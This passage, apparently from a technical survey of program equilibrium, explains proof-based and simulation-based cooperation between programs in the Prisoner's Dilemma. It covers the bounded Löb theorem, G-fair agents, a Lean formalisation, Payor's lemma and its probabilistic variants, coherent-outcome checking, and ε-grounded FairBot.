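9. □{c lg k} ψ[k], by the law of instances from line 8.
10. □{g(k)} ψ[k], because g(k) is larger than c lg k.
11. p[k], from lines 7 and 10.

The value g(k) must be small enough in line 6 that a proof of ψ[k] and its verification fit within f(k), and large enough in line 10 to hold the proof of ψ[k] that line 9 provides. S must itself be able to verify both comparisons, which is not a problem for simple functions such as f(k) = k.

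The theorem's threshold k₂ is an ordinary number, although Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, argues that it might not be. He accepts that the theorem may be correct but doubts that it applies to real programs, because first-order axioms for arithmetic also hold in non-standard models, which contain "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If k₂ were such a number, the theorem would not apply to any program that someone could run. Stevens reaches this conclusion by reading the whole theorem, including the words "for some number k₂", as a sentence inside a model of arithmetic. The theorem is a claim about S from outside, and the numeral for k₂ occurs in the sentence that S proves. Since S is sound, that sentence is true of the ordinary numbers. A weaker version of his worry remains, because the theorem gives no value for k₂, and an ordinary number can still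 be far too large for any computer.

### Cooperation with copies and with others

For self-cooperation, let p[k] be the sentence FBₖ(FBₖ) = C, and let f(k) = k. If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, FBₖ finds one and cooperates, so p[k] is true. S can prove this for all k at once by reasoning about the code. The bounded Löb theorem then gives a k₂ such that FBₖ cooperates with itself for every k > k₂. By the law of instances, p[k] has a proof whose length is a multiple of lg k, which for large k is far below the limit of k characters.

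CUPOD defects against itself for large k, like its unbounded counterpart. In self-play, the agent that cooperates by default therefore defects, while the agent that defects by default cooperates.

With f(k) = k, the premise leaves no room for extra steps between the proof of p[k] and the proof that the program is looking for. Such steps are often needed, as in the match between two differently written FairBots. Setting f(k) to half of k, rounded down, leaves room for them. If the joint statement has a proof of at most k/2 characters and the extra steps take d characters, the full proof fits within k characters when k is at least 2d.

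Critch and colleagues use this device for an agent called CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When two CIMCICs play each other, a short proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines into a proof of the conditional, which makes both cooperate. So two CIMCICs cooperate for large k, and CIMCIC and FBₖ also cooperate with each other.

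Critch's 2016 preprint extends the result to a much larger class of agents. Let |X| be the length of X's source code and let G be an increasing function. An agent Aₖ with parameter k is *G-fair* if S proves, for every opponent X:

□{k + G(|X|)} [X(Aₖ) = C] → Aₖ(X) = C

In words, Aₖ cooperates whenever there is a sufficiently short proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The definition does not require the agent to search for proofs or to defect in any circumstances, so CooperateBot satisfies it trivially. It also allows the two players to have different programming languages and different budgets. The robust cooperation theorem says:

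*If A and B are G-fair and G grows fast enough, there is a number r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other for all m, n > r.*

When e is linear, it is enough for G(ℓ) to outgrow every multiple of ℓ. To prove this, let p[k] be the statement that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than k. Suppose that p[k] has a proof of at most k/2 characters. Filling in the numerals for m and n turns it into a proof that Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ, and adds some multiple of lg m + lg n characters. Since m is greater than k, the original proof takes fewer than m/2 characters, which leaves more than enough room for the multiple of lg m. G(|Bₙ|) covers the multiple of lg n, because the source code of Bₙ contains the number n. The resulting proof is therefore short enough for G-fairness to apply, so Aₘ cooperates. The same argument works for Bₙ, so p[k] follows from the assumption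 that it has a short proof, and the bounded Löb theorem applies.

Without the allowance, an agent with a small budget could not deal with an opponent whose parameter is so large that writing it down would use up the budget.

CUPOD shows why the definition requires S to *prove* the implication. If S is consistent, CUPOD cooperates with every opponent that provably cooperates with it, because S cannot also prove that the opponent defects. But S could prove this for all k only by proving its own consistency, so CUPOD is not G-fair. The bounded FairBot defects against it.

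Critch and colleagues conclude from the criterion that, to win a bounded FairBot's cooperation, a program has to cooperate in a way that others can verify within their budgets. A program whose code is too tangled for others to verify may cooperate every time and still receive no cooperation in return. The agents therefore reward legible cooperation, and since G-fair agents do the same, they also reward programs for rewarding it.

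Searching for proofs in alphabetical order takes exponentially long, but the proof of the theorem does not depend on the order. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs first try the proof of their own mutual cooperation, they finish in a fraction of a second. This requires the programmer to know that proof beforehand. Critch and colleagues leave open the problem of getting two such programs to cooperate on an ordinary computer using a realistic heuristic search.

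Critch and colleagues call provability logic a highly promising line of investigation, but they do not consider it settled that existing results in logic provide bounded versions of all modal agents. They ask for a counterpart of GL that records the proof length needed at every box. The computer program that calculates the outcomes of matches between modal agents could then also report how large the proof-length bound k has to be.

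### A concrete proof system

Critch's theorem applies to any system that meets his assumptions, and the 2022 paper does not specify one. Duclaux and colleagues specify a system, also called S, in the language of arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action. S has the axioms of PA and an axiom that makes one of the constants 0 and the other 1 but does not determine which is which. It also has a second copy of this axiom with the constants exchanged.

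This vagueness is useful because it means that swapping the two constants throughout a proof always produces another proof of the same length. Cooperation and defection are therefore interchangeable in S, and Duclaux and colleagues use this symmetry to settle the match between the bounded FairBot and CUPOD.

Proofs in this system are trees in which every node carries a finite set of formulas. The length of a proof is the total number of symbols in these sets, plus one for each node, plus the symbols in any term used as the example for an existential claim. Every symbol counts as one, since otherwise the swap could not preserve length. Only finitely many proofs have length at most k, so a bounded search is finite. A proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves.

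Critch's assumptions can now be checked. The system S extends PA, so it can express every computable function, and it writes numbers in binary. The proof of the bounded Löb theorem does not use abbreviations. For proof checking, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound than the 2022 paper assumed. If a sentence has a proof of length n, S can verify this in a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n.

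Doubling the length of a proof could thus multiply the bound on the work of verifying it by about 65,000, whereas a linear bound would only double. The theorem still holds, because line 4 of the argument applies the bound only to proofs of length g(k), which can be very short compared with k. For example, if f(k) = k and g(k) = (lg k)², the work of verification is at most some constant multiple of (lg k)³², and k eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm.

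The theorem guarantees cooperation only when k is large enough. Leaving constant factors aside, k overtakes (lg k)³² only at 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The theorem, as proved for this system, therefore does not guarantee cooperation for any search short enough for a physical computer to carry out. A different g would lower the threshold somewhat, and cooperation may well begin at far smaller budgets than this argument can guarantee.

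Duclaux and colleagues' version of the theorem has f(k) = k and a slightly stronger conclusion, that p[k] has a proof of length at most k for every k above the threshold. To apply the theorem to the bounded FairBot, they must show that S proves the premise. Like Saitou and Noguchi, they reason about models instead of writing out a derivation. The premise holds in every model of PA, whichever of the two constants is 0, so S proves it. This argument shows that a proof exists but not how long it is, which is another reason the threshold remains unknown.

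Outcomes are easier to analyse when they depend on a proof search failing because the target statement is false. For example, FBₖ defects against DefectBot for every k, because a sound proof system has no proof of any length that DefectBot cooperates.

### The Lean development

Duclaux and colleagues have formalised the whole theory in Lean: the system S, the lengths of its proofs, a small programming language for the agents, and the outcomes of their matches. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines of code, with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the rest.

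Some 96,000 of the lines, about 60%, prove the polynomial bound on the resources needed for verification, which the earlier paper assumed in one line. The first 23,000 lines derived the bounded Löb theorem and the bounded FairBot's self-cooperation, but both results still depended on assuming that bound.

Language models wrote the proofs, but this makes little difference to the reliability of the theorems. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each inference, accepts or rejects a proof regardless of where it came from. The development contains no unproved steps and adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones. It builds on the library in which Saitou and Noguchi formalised Gödel's theorems.

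The kernel cannot check whether the definitions mean what their names suggest. If the definition of proof length were wrong, Lean would certify correct theorems about the wrong quantity. Duclaux and colleagues therefore single out ten definitions on which every result rests, including the theory, the length of a proof, the bounded box and the rules for running a program. A sceptical reader has to examine these definitions and trust the underlying library, but can leave the remaining lines to the kernel.

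The certified outcomes concern programs written in the formalisation's own small language. Each outcome is proved either for every k or only for all sufficiently large k, as with the bounded FairBot's cooperation with itself. The searches are finite but much too long to run, so Lean instead verifies proofs about what they would find.

Twelve programs, including the bounded FairBot, CUPOD and CIMCIC, form 78 pairings, counting each program's match with itself. The development determines the outcome of 69. For the other nine, it proves only what would happen if a certain short proof existed and what would happen if it did not. Deciding which case holds runs into the bounded consistency problem, the open question of how briefly a theory can prove that it has no short contradiction.

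## The case for a weaker logic

The most resource-intensive step in the bounded version of Löb's theorem is internal necessitation, which goes from a proof to a proof that the proof exists. The argument also depends on an auxiliary self-referential sentence unrelated to the game. In early 2023 James Payor and Andrew Critch proposed doing without both. They argued that a much weaker logic than GL is enough for programs to cooperate on the basis of proofs, if the programs try to prove something slightly different.

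### Payor's lemma

Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, credits Payor with this lemma:

*If ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x.*

Löb's theorem has the premise □x → x, so there x must follow from its own provability. In Payor's lemma, x must follow from the provability of that implication. The proof takes six lines:

1. ⊢ x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. ⊢ □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
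3. ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, the premise.
4. ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. ⊢ □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

Apart from propositional logic, the proof of Payor's lemma uses only necessitation and distribution. Logicians call a modal logic *normal* if it includes these two laws, and the weakest normal logic is K. The lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, whatever □ means.

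A comment on Critch's post proves the lemma with Kripke semantics instead. Suppose □(□x → x) → x is true at every world, but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world w where x is false. But □x is true at v, so x is true at w, a contradiction.

This argument works regardless of which worlds see which, whereas Löb's theorem can fail if a world sees itself. If a world sees only itself and x is false there, Payor's lemma still holds, because its premise is also false there.

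*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof of cooperation by how many steps one has to take through the worlds of a Kripke frame before reaching a contradiction. By this measure, cooperation takes two steps with Payor's approach and four with Löb's. The post describes two as the natural number for a player who imagines an opponent imagining the player.

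### Cooperation in a group

Critch applies the lemma to groups, and uses three agents as his example. Let A, B and C say that the first, second and third agent cooperates, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. The agents may use different proof systems, provided that each extends PA. Write □₁, □₂ and □₃ for provability in the three systems, and ■X for □₁X ∧ □₂X ∧ □₃X, which means that all three prove X. The theorem is:

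*If PA proves □₁(■E → E) → A, □₂(■E → E) → B and □₃(■E → E) → C, then PA proves E.*

Let E be the statement that all three agents cooperate, and let ■ mean "all three agents can prove that". Each agent cooperates if it can prove ■E → E, that is, that if all three can prove E, then E is true. Together, the three conditions give ■(■E → E) → E. Each agent's provability operator obeys necessitation and distribution, so ■ does too, and E follows by Payor's lemma.

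If the three systems are finite extensions of PA, ■ is provability in PA plus one axiom, the disjunction of three conjunctions, one for each agent's additional axioms. For example, if one agent adds the consistency of PA and another adds its inconsistency, the disjunction is trivially true, and the statements that all the agents can prove are exactly the theorems of PA. Two FairBots with contradictory theories rely on this shared core. A reader of the post pointed out that the construction also works for infinitely many additional axioms, since one can take a disjunction for every choice of finitely many axioms from each system.

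In a sequel, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch restates the proof in ordinary words. He calls a group trustworthy if it will cooperate whenever it verifies that it will, which is the formula □x → x. The lemma's premise is that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. Any group that verifiably cooperates is verifiably trustworthy, because cooperating makes □x → x true. By the premise, verified cooperation therefore leads to cooperation, so the group is trustworthy. The group can verify this argument, so by the premise it cooperates.

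Critch claims that his proof of group cooperation is roughly three times shorter than one using Löb's theorem, with about 6 lines of logic against about 18. The longer count includes the proof of Löb's theorem, and someone who already has that theorem needs hardly any more lines. If each agent cooperates when everyone can prove E, then ■E → E follows immediately, and Löb's theorem gives E. The shorter proof helps a reader learning the subject from the beginning, or a program that has to find the whole argument unaided. The comparison also counts only the number of lines, which may differ greatly in length.

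### Payor's constructions

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) describes five arrangements that produce cooperation. The right-hand column gives the laws of provability that their proofs use.

| | Conditions | Laws used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ↔ □(A → B); □A → B | Necessitation, distribution, internal necessitation |
| 2 | □(□A → B) → A; □A → B | Necessitation |
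| 3 | □X → A; □A → B; X ↔ □(□X → B) | Necessitation, distribution, internal necessitation |
| 4 | □(□A → B ∧ C) → A, and likewise for B and C | Necessitation, distribution, internal necessitation |
| 5 | □X → A ∧ B ∧ C; X ↔ □(□X → A ∧ B ∧ C) | Necessitation |

In the first arrangement, A tries to prove that its own cooperation implies B's. B cooperates when A provably does, so A has to prove that its cooperation would always be provable. This works only if A never cooperates for any reason other than finding this proof. The second arrangement avoids this difficulty by replacing A with □A. The implication □A → B is then B's rule, so A can prove it immediately and both cooperate. Payor considers this the cleanest construction for two agents.

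The third arrangement moves the reasoning into a separate component X, which "activates" if it can prove that its provable activation would make B cooperate. In the fourth, each agent looks for a proof that the others would cooperate if its own cooperation were provable. The proof of mutual cooperation removes one agent at a time. With three agents, assuming □C leaves A and B with a two-player problem, which they solve. This makes □C → A ∧ B provable, as C requires. Unlike the proof of Critch's theorem, this one needs internal necessitation when there are three or more agents.

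The fifth arrangement again uses a single component X, which the whole group now trusts. It has the simplest proof, but Payor does not prefer it outright, because a group that delegates its checking to a leader can be manipulated if the leader checks badly.

By the end of the post, Payor was less sure that he had avoided Löb's theorem. He noticed that one can prove the theorem with the same kind of component. Suppose ⊢ □A → A, and let X be a sentence with X ↔ □(X → A).

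1. ⊢ X → □X, by internal necessitation, because X is equivalent to a boxed sentence.
2. ⊢ X → □A, since X implies both □(X → A) and □X.
3. ⊢ X → A, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. ⊢ □(X → A), by necessitation, and so ⊢ X.
5. ⊢ A, from lines 3 and 4.

He wrote, "Maybe these are more like Löb than I thought." He later added that the results on probability described below made him suspect again that the constructions had a better foundation than Löb's theorem, but that he could not yet explain why.

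### The same agent within GL

For agents that search for proofs in PA, the resemblance is complete. GL proves:

□(□E → E) ↔ □E

This is the equivalence used to solve the equation p ↔ (□p → q), and its right-to-left half is line 2 in the proof of Payor's lemma. An agent that looks for a proof of □E → E therefore makes the same move in every match as an agent that looks for a proof of E. With two players, E is A ∧ B, and the fixed point of A ↔ □(A ∧ B) is □B, so this agent is FairBot. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* was followed in July 2026 by a post from the same author titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*.

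The two-player agent in that post has the definition A ↔ □(□A → B). It satisfies FairBot's equation too, and showing this does not even require Löb's axiom. The argument comes from the comments on Critch's post:

1. A → □A, by internal necessitation, because A is equivalent to a boxed sentence. Hence also A → □□A.
2. A → □B, because A implies □(□A → B) and, by line 1, □□A.
3. □B → A, because □B implies □(□A → B).

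Line 2 also shows that the agent is unexploitable if PA is sound, since it cooperates only when its opponent provably does. This argument requires internal necessitation, because A → □B can fail without it. It fails at the first of four worlds in a row, where only the next world is accessible from each and B is true only at the third. The equation makes A true at the first world, although B is false at the second.

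Going from FairBot's equation back to Payor's does require Löb's axiom. At a world that sees only itself, two FairBots can both defect, because neither is provably cooperating there. Excluding this outcome takes Löb's axiom, which rules out such worlds. Payor's equation excludes it without the axiom. If A were false at such a world, □A would be false too, which would make □A → B true and force A to cooperate.

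It also introduces a danger, which one reader of Critch's post noticed. An implication with a false antecedent is true, so an agent that proved ■E false would have proved ■E → E, and would cooperate with a group that was certain not to cooperate. Suppose a group consists of one of Critch's agents and a DefectBot, both using PA. E is then equivalent to ⊥, so the agent cooperates if PA proves □⊥ → ⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. Only Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's theorem, keeps the agent from being exploited. K doesn't rule out a provable statement of consistency, so the agent would be exploitable there. Critch's agents therefore need Löb's theorem to protect them from a defector, even though they can cooperate with each other without it.

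The reader wondered why anyone would build an agent with such a self-destructive property. A commenter replied that □A → B is a substitute for the counterfactual "if Alice legibly cooperated, Bob would cooperate back", but conceded that the construction may work only "because two different weirdnesses are canceling each other out". The first is that a false antecedent makes an implication true, and the second is that PA cannot prove that a search will fail.

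### Looking for a Payor-style PrudentBot

If one hypothesis about the agent's own move is useful, a second might replace PrudentBot's test against DefectBot, which many readers find arbitrary. The author of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* proposed in the comments that the agent should consider what its opponent does if the agent provably cooperates, and also what it does if the agent provably defects. With P for the agent's cooperation and Q for the opponent's, this gives:

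P ↔ □[(□P → Q) ∧ (□¬P → ¬Q)]

The author soon found that the agent could not be shown to cooperate with FairBot, even assuming that PA is consistent, and called the problem apparently fatal, which it is. If PA is inconsistent, it proves both P and ¬P, so the two tests require both Q and ¬Q. The formula in square brackets therefore implies that PA is consistent, and PA proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So P is equivalent to □⊥ whatever the opponent does, and the agent defects against everyone, like the version of PrudentBot that makes both its tests in PA.

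PrudentBot's own remedy, adding the hypothesis ¬□⊥ inside the box, only partly works. The new agent cooperates with FairBot, but also with CooperateBot. The new agent's move is still equivalent to a boxed sentence, so □⊥ → P is provable. A proof that the agent defects would then yield a proof that PA is consistent. Under the hypothesis ¬□⊥, "the agent provably defects" is therefore false, and every opponent passes the second test.

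Another commenter's SharkBot keeps the first test, □(□P → Q), and weakens the second to ◇(□¬P → ¬Q), where ◇ again means "PA does not refute". The commenter was "pretty sure" that SharkBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but a table for the match with FairBot gives a different result. FairBot's move Q is □P, so SharkBot's first test is always true.

| World | ◇(□¬P → ¬Q) | SharkBot | FairBot |
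|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | D | C |
| 1 | false | D | D |
| 2 | true | C | D |
| 3 | true | C | D |

SharkBot cooperates with FairBot, but PA cannot prove this because the second test includes a claim that PA fails to refute something. FairBot finds no proof and defects, so SharkBot gets 0. SharkBot defects against its own copy.

One participant still defended SharkBot's design for players that may run out of time before finishing a proof. SharkBot cooperates if it fails to prove that it could get away with defecting. An agent that cooperates only after proving that it could not get away with defecting will defect if it runs out of time, perhaps against a more capable opponent that can see what it is doing.

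Another suggestion from the discussion uses explicit proof lengths. The agent finds the shortest proof that it can obtain mutual cooperation, then searches somewhat further for a proof that it could defect and still have the opponent cooperate. If it finds none, it cooperates. The limit on the second search is meant to let the opponent check that no such proof will be found. The proposer had not tested the idea and warned that it might fail.

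### Proofs of limited length

In the comments on his post, Critch conjectured a bounded form of the lemma. If x is equivalent to the existence of a long proof that a short proof of x would imply x, then x has a proof of medium length. Let x be a statement about programs with parameter k, and let the premise be

□{a}(□{b}x → x) → x,

where a and b are the numbers of characters allowed for the outer and the inner proof. The six lines then go through if a is at least some fixed multiple of b + lg k. Line 2 extends a proof of x by a few steps, and lines 5 and 6 need only the law of instances. None of them requires a proof about the checking of another proof. The degree-16 polynomial that made the threshold for bounded FairBots so enormous never enters the calculation.

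The outer budget must not be too large, however. A proof that checks every text of at most b characters has length roughly exponential in b. Suppose that a exceeds this length and that an agent cooperates with B if it finds a proof of at most a characters that □{b}A implies B. If A has a proof of at most b characters, the agent cooperates, by soundness. If A has no such proof, the agent can prove that none exists. The implication then follows trivially, so the agent cooperates in this case too. It therefore cooperates with every opponent, even DefectBot.

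A further comment proposes an agent that looks for longer and longer proofs. At stage i, it searches for a proof, at most i steps long, of the statement that its opponent will cooperate if the agent's own cooperation has a proof of at most i + C steps. A successful search is meant to yield a proof that the agent cooperates with only a constant number C of additional steps, so that the hypothesis is true whenever the agent acts on it. But this requires a proof that the search succeeded, which is internal necessitation again. Duclaux and colleagues' best bound for this step is polynomial, so a constant allowance may not be enough.

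### Probability in place of proof

The weaker logic has its strongest attraction for agents that are merely confident of something. Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, lets □x mean that x has a probability above some fixed threshold c between 0 and 1. His theory can express statements about its own probability function p, and he assumes two rules:

- If ⊢ x, then ⊢ p(x) = 1.
- If ⊢ x → y, then ⊢ p(x) ≤ p(y).

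The first rule gives necessitation. The second gives a weak form of distribution, by which ⊢ x → y implies ⊢ □x → □y. Ordinary distribution fails because, with a threshold of 0.9, x and x → y can each have probability 0.91 while y has only 0.82. Each further inference of this kind can lower the probability further. But the proof of Payor's lemma uses distribution only in line 2, where it is applied to a tautology and the weak form is enough, so all six lines remain valid.

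Löb's theorem has no such version, and Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, explains why we should not expect one. He reads the theorem as making trust in one's belief about x equivalent to believing x, but a person can be confident that their opinion of x is accurate and still think x very unlikely. He also complains that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because it can depend on whether the players reason in PA or PA+1. This dependence exists for PrudentBots but not for two FairBots, which need only a shared core.

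Demski introduced his result as "too good to be true?" and asked readers to check it. A theory that assigns probability 1 to every sentence satisfies both rules, which shows that they are consistent but not that they describe sensible beliefs. He suggested adding a rule that refutable sentences have probability 0, along with the usual rules for combining probabilities. It is unclear whether the enlarged set of rules is consistent, because the theory can then form sentences such as "this sentence has a probability below one half". He conjectured that many theories of self-referential probability would allow some version of the lemma, and called his theorem very limited evidence for that.

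Later that year, *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* argued that the system from *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* satisfies the two laws the lemma needs, and that groups of agents with probabilistic beliefs could therefore cooperate. In October 2024 its author added a note calling the framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, but stood by some of the core intuitions. In 2025 Demski was still unsure how to turn the probabilistic lemma into a general procedure for making decisions.

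The rule that refutable sentences have probability 0 also brings back the danger of a false antecedent. Suppose one of Critch's agents is in a group with DefectBot, and let □ mean "has probability above c". The theory refutes E, so it proves that p(E) = 0 and therefore that □E is false. Then □E → E is a theorem, and so is □(□E → E), so the agent cooperates with DefectBot. The agent was protected in PA because a refutation of E there does not yield a proof that E is unprovable. An agent that cooperates when p(E) itself exceeds c would correctly defect here. But for a group of such agents, the definition gives only E ↔ □E, which is consistent with both p(E) = 0 and p(E) = 1, so they are not guaranteed to cooperate.

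## The case for doing without proofs

Payor's programs look for a different proof than FairBot does, but they still need to find one before they cooperate. Two other approaches use no proofs. A checker can look for a pair of moves that satisfies both programs' conditions, or each program can simulate the other, if something stops the simulations from nesting forever.

### Outcomes that fit both programs

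Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, wanted programs to respond to an opponent's behaviour rather than to its source text. No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave the same way, so they replaced full programs with small decision trees. Each branch has a *guard*, a condition on the players' moves in past, present or future rounds. Because the trees are finite, the guards can be evaluated by model checking, which tests whether a finite system satisfies a logical formula.

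An outcome is *coherent* if every player's move agrees with that player's guards. The table shows whether each of the four outcomes of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is coherent for two pairs of programs. In one pair, each program cooperates if and only if the other does. In the other pair, Row copies Column's move and Column plays the opposite of Row's move.

| Row, Column | Both copy | Row copies, Column does the opposite |
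|---|---|---|
| C, C | coherent | Column should have defected |
| C, D | both moves are wrong | Row should have defected |
| D, C | both moves are wrong | Row should have cooperated |
| D, D | coherent | Column should have cooperated |

Two copiers therefore have two coherent outcomes, and a copier has none against its opposite. In the approach's favour, rewording a guard without changing its meaning makes no difference, and no coherent outcome has a copier cooperating with a defector. Van der Hoek and colleagues do not regard several outcomes, or none, as a defect, because a game can also have several Nash equilibria or none. But Nash equilibria concern which strategies players might choose, whereas here the players have already chosen their programs and the match must have a result. If a pair of programs has no single outcome, it has no definite payoffs either, so we cannot say whether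 a player would gain by switching.

They also consider a more cautious guard, "I cooperate if and only if, given that I cooperate, the other player does too". They report that mutual cooperation and mutual defection both remain coherent when both players use it. This is a slip, because a player who defects makes the conditional true and so should have cooperated. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only coherent outcome. The new guard has a worse problem against DefectBot, where it amounts to "I cooperate if and only if I defect" and no outcome is coherent.

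Finding an outcome can also be hard. Checking a proposed outcome takes polynomial time, but van der Hoek and colleagues prove that deciding whether a coherent one exists is NP-complete. Their proof turns any propositional formula into a match. Each variable becomes a player who may make either move, and one extra player has guards that no move satisfies unless the formula is true. A coherent outcome then exists exactly when some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, and nobody knows a fast general method for deciding whether such an assignment exists.

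### What the box changes

A match has exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself through a circle of guards. This condition always holds when guards refer only to earlier rounds. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players who both use tit-for-tat and start by cooperating will cooperate throughout. The condition rules out the circular guards of the one-shot game, where both players use "I cooperate if you cooperate now".

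The box in GL removes the circularity in a similar way. If we think of the worlds in the chain as rounds, □φ means "φ held in every earlier round", and a fully modalized formula refers only to earlier rounds. Those rounds therefore determine its value in the current one, which is why the modal fixed point is unique. On this reading, FairBot plays grim trigger, cooperating until the opponent first defects and then defecting forever. The rounds are only a device for calculation, since the programs move just once.

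Adding one box fixes either match in the table. Let A and B be the statements that Row and Column cooperate, and suppose Row uses FairBot's rule, A ↔ □B. If Column copies Row's move, then A ↔ □A, which is the equation for FairBot against itself, and both cooperate. If Column does the opposite, then A ↔ □¬A, so Row defects and Column cooperates. Adding a box also fixes the cautious guard. Against DefectBot, A ↔ □(A → B) becomes A ↔ □¬A, and the agent defects.

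### Running the opponent

A program that runs its opponent and copies the result works well as long as the opponent does not simulate it in return. Oesterheld made mutual simulation possible by adding a small random chance of stopping. His program is called ε-grounded FairBot, or εGFB:

```
εGFB(X):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return X(εGFB)
```

He compares it to tit-for-tat, with the simulated match taking the place of the previous round. When two copies of εGFB play each other, each level of simulation stops the process with probability ε. The probability of exactly n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε, and the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is nine for ε = 0.1. The process ends with probability 1, the innermost program cooperates, and every program above it copies that move. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1, however small ε is.

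To see when this is an equilibrium, we can write a player's payoff in Howard's version of the game as 1, minus 1 if the player cooperates, plus 2 if the opponent does. Suppose that a program X cooperates with εGFB with probability q. Then εGFB cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and X's expected payoff is

1 − q + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

If ε is at most 1/2, X can do no better than to cooperate with certainty and get 2. Two εGFBs with ε no greater than 1/2 are therefore in program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 because an opponent's cooperation is worth 3 in its version of the game. The players can use different values of ε, and one of them can use 0, since the other program will stop the simulation.

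Unlike FairBot, εGFB is exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so its average payoff is 1 − ε instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting. Reducing ε makes the loss smaller but the simulations longer. At ε = 0.01, two copies playing each other need 99 nested simulations on average.

### Why simulate instead of prove?

The best argument for simulation is that people can use it now. εGFB needs no formal system or agreed encoding of proofs, and a programmer can write it in a few lines. With ε = 0.1, the chance that two copies need more than 200 nested simulations is below one in a billion. By comparison, the best-specified version of the bounded Löb theorem guarantees cooperation between two bounded FairBots only at search lengths around 10⁷⁷.

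*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) also points out that one can still simulate an opponent such as a large neural network, even though it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld said he liked the proof-based work but wondered which programs one can prove things about in practice. Filan suggested that the proofs stand in for well-founded beliefs about the other player. Oesterheld shared this view but called it more metaphorical, with some distance between the mathematics and any real use. On that reading, proof-based cooperation depends on whether something like Löb's theorem holds for beliefs, which Filan left open.

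A simulation, however, yields only a sample of what an opponent does, whereas a proof can cover every case. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which one sample is too few. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to Player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose that Player 1's program runs Player 2's once and sends the money if that run returns the $4. If Player 2's program is greedy with probability q, its expected payoff is

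(1 − q)(2 + 4q) = 2 + 2q − 4q².

Being greedy a quarter of the time thus earns Player 2 $2.25 on average, more than the $2 for always being fair. If Player 1 requires two fair runs, Player 2's expected payoff from being greedy with probability q is 2 − 6q² + 4q³, which is never above 2, and fairness is an equilibrium. Player 1 can take two independent samples here because Player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone. When both programs simulate, extra samples can make the simulations multiply.

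Simulation also depends on the opponent's program halting. If the opponent runs forever, εGFB does too with probability 1 − ε, while a bounded FairBot finishes its search and defects. Cooper and colleagues define payoffs only for programs that halt against each other, and their general limits on simulation exclude programs that deliberately loop after detecting a wrong move.

### More players and other games

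With three players, the obvious extension of εGFB simulates both opponents. Each simulation can start two more, and for ε below 1/2 the process halts with probability only ε/(1 − ε), which is 1/9 for ε = 0.1. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent is sometimes enough, as in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where defecting punishes everyone. This method fails when a program has to punish one particular player, because a simulated defection may be a punishment for another player's defection.

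Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program fix in advance how deep its simulations will go. A program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it moves at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs on sequences with some of the initial numbers removed, so that they have smaller counts and stop sooner. The results form a history like that of a repeated game, which the program can use to determine who defected first. The same simulations recur so often that, if their results aren't stored, the expected running time is infinite for small ε. Storing them makes the expected running time polynomial in 1/ε, provided the program's strategy is itself quick to compute.

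If all the programs can read the same random sequence, this construction can sustain nearly all the equilibrium payoffs that Tennenholtz's text comparison can. Any average payoffs the players can reach, even by coordinating their random choices, are possible in equilibrium if every player gets strictly more than their threat point.

If each program has only its own random numbers, programs that simulate each other can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing. Any two pirates can hire a lawyer, who ensures they get 9 each whatever the third does.

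Suppose pirate 1's program defects with probability 3/4, and decides when to do so using a random number that stays the same throughout any one pirate's simulations. Each of the others then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4. Because they draw their random numbers separately, both detect it with probability at most 9/16. Pirate 1 therefore gains by defecting, averaging 10.75 even if the others hire a lawyer every time, and about 10.66 if they punish by defecting instead.

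This argument covers Cooper and colleagues' own construction. They prove by a related argument that, without shared randomness, programs that reliably halt and use their opponents' code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Programs that compare texts can sustain it, because 10 is above the pirates' threat points. Oesterheld notes that existing proof-based approaches also do not yield Tennenholtz's full result for many players, so this limitation is not a reason to prefer proofs.

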